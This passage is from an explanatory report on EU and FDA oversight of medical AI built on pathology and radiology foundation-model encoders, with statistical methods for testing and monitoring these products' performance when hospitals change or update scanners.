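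The final duties may be lighter. The Commission can now limit the AI Act's requirements where a sector's own law has similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device laws the primary framework for medical AI.

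The AI Act also has rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to document their models, give companies that build on those models the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expands the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

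UNI and Virchow probably don't count as general-purpose models under these rules. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give two indicators of such a model: training that used more than $10^{23}$ computing operations, and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. A pathology encoder generates only embeddings. It also isn't a medical device by itself, because it makes no diagnosis until somebody adds a classifier.

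EU law therefore regulates most medical encoders only through the device maker. From August 2028, the AI Act will require the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Components under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so a maker could be legally responsible for an encoder whose developer owes it no information.

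### How much should developers disclose?

In testimony to an FDA advisory committee, the American College of Radiology (ACR) called for mandatory, detailed documentation of a foundation model's origins and training data. The ACR also asked FDA for guidance on evaluating foundation models, with stricter oversight for riskier ones (RAPS, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*). In October 2026, groups representing hospitals and doctors urged FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

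Business groups put more weight on testing the product. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks FDA to judge each device by its performance on specific tasks under the conditions of its intended use. The technology trade association CTA wants FDA to check first whether existing oversight already covers generative devices. In a passage that Innolitics quotes, FDA's discussion paper also calls for evaluating the finished device "and not the foundation model standing alone".

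The case for device-level testing is strong, because the same scanner trace can make one classifier fail without affecting another. A description of the pretraining data is a poor substitute for a test. Classifiers built on DinoBloom, for example, failed even on collections used to pretrain it.

But a maker can test only the scanners that exist, and good results on two of them are weak evidence about a third. Device tests also don't show which products share an encoder, so a hospital or regulator that learns of a flaw can't trace it to other products. Printing the encoder's name and version on the label would make that possible and reveal few trade secrets. It seems the most useful disclosure relative to what makers would give up.

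As a compromise, FDA has suggested a voluntary master file in which a foundation-model developer would give the agency confidential information about training data, known failures and plans for announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but hospitals would not see it. In MedTech Dive, one lawyer compared the arrangement to a gel-capsule maker describing its ingredients to FDA without revealing them to the drug company. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

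The master-file programme already exists, and FDA suggested it to Innolitics in 2024 for a model that served as a component of another company's device. An encoder developer could probably submit a master file now, but many may not, because they have "limited incentive to disclose", as FDA's paper acknowledges.

### A test before changing scanners

A pathology department has a great advantage when it changes scanners, because it can scan its old slides again on the new one. It should do this before the old scanner is removed. Stains fade, so scanning each slide on both machines at about the same time gives a better comparison than using a file from years ago.

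The department might choose 100 slides with confirmed cancer and a few hundred without, including faint stains and borderline cases. The cancers should resemble those the department usually sees. It then runs both sets of scans through the product at the threshold in use and compares the scores, the number of patients whose scores cross the threshold, and the sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the product flags 90 of the 100 cancers on the old scanner and 87 on the new one, having lost four and gained one. If $b$ is the number lost, $c$ the number gained and $n$ the number of cancers, the 95% margin of error on the change in sensitivity is about

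$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 4.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

With 100 different patients on each scanner, the margin would be 8.8 points. Even the paired test does not rule out a loss of about 7 points, so a department that can't accept such a loss needs more slides.

The department can also simulate stains that it doesn't have. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues developed a method for this in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026). They measured dye colours and intensities in the PLISM images, then recoloured 738 patients' bowel-cancer slides to match four extreme staining conditions. On these slides they ran 306 classifiers that predict microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that helps doctors choose treatment. All but six used UNI2-h, H-optimus-1 or Virchow2 as a frozen encoder.

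The gap between a classifier's AUC under its best and worst staining conditions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. More accurate classifiers tended to be slightly more stable, but the correlation was weak (−0.28), so accuracy was a poor guide to stability. The method changes only colour, not sharpness or file compression. Schoenpflug and colleagues measured stability by AUC, which would miss a uniform shift in the scores, so a department that uses the method should also count the cases whose scores cross the decision threshold.

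A radiology department can't rescan its patients just for a test, so it has to start with a phantom, an object made for test scans. It can scan the phantom on the old and new machines and compare the noise, the sharpness and, if the AI's maker gives access, the model's embeddings. This can reveal a large shift, but it can't measure the AI's sensitivity to real disease.

The next step is to run the product on patients from the new machine without showing the results to their doctors. The hospital compares the scores with those from similar patients on the old machine. With 1,000 healthy patients, it can estimate a specificity of 90% to within about 2 points, so a flood of false alarms would show up quickly. Measuring sensitivity takes far longer. If the product detects a share $p$ of $n$ cancers, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

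$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The last column of the table assumes breast screening in which 0.6% of examinations show a cancer.

| Cancers detected | 95% interval for sensitivity | Examinations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% | 8,300 |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% | 16,700 |
| 360 of 400 | 87–93% | 66,700 |

A service that screens 20,000 women a year would need ten months to collect 100 cancers. Even then, if the product detected 90 of them, that would not prove a sensitivity of at least 85%. The count also leaves out cancers that neither the product nor the radiologists noticed, which may appear only years later. Until the numbers are large enough, radiologists shouldn't rely on the product to rule out cancer in images from the new machine.

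### Monitoring after the change

The cheapest way to monitor for untested equipment is to check the file headers of radiology images, which normally record the scanner's model and software version. A hospital can set an alarm for any combination it hasn't tested.

It can also chart the share of patients flagged. If the usual share is 10%, chance alone will rarely push it more than three standard deviations higher, which means above 19% in a batch of 100 examinations or above 14% in a batch of 500. The jump after the software update in Scottish breast screening would have crossed the 19% limit within about 100 examinations. As the earlier calculations showed, either a faulty threshold or a real rise in disease could set off such an alarm, so somebody has to investigate.

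A loss of sensitivity to a rare disease may not trigger an alarm. Suppose sensitivity falls from 90% to 45% in the breast-screening example and the false alarms stay the same. The share of women flagged falls by only $0.006 \times 0.45$, or 0.27 percentage points. With 10% of women flagged, it takes about 47,000 examinations for the margin of error to become that small. By then, the product would have missed about 128 more cancers than it would have at 90% sensitivity.

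Checking a random sample of negative results doesn't help much either. Among 500 women whom the product did not flag, an expert would expect to find 0.3 missed cancers if sensitivity is 90%, and 1.8 if it is 45%. The hospital learns more by checking whether the product flagged each confirmed cancer. At 90% sensitivity, the product should have flagged about 18 of the next 20 cancers, compared with nine at 45%. It takes about 3,300 examinations to find 20 cancers, and the check works properly only if radiologists also look for cancer in the images the product did not flag.

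It isn't settled who should do this work. In a discussion paper, the FDA raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, through repeated benchmark tests, review of sampled results by independent clinicians, and checks for drift. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) notes that the agency also asks how to monitor a foundation model that the device maker doesn't control. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working but that this is "not always happening". Large academic hospitals do a lot of their own checking, which small hospitals may not be able to afford.

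### Failures in use

The Scottish screening evaluation is still the clearest documented case of a scanner's software update disrupting a commercial AI product, though the product had no role in patients' care during the evaluation. There seems to be no public recall or regulator's warning about a clinical model built on a foundation model failing because of a scanner change.

That is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. These products are new, and a missed cancer looks the same to the hospital whether the cause was the scanner, the encoder or a tumour that was hard to see. An American hospital that notices a jump in false alarms does not have to report it if nobody was seriously harmed. It can still file a voluntary report, and if the report includes the scanner's software version and the AI product's version, FDA can look for the same combination at other hospitals.
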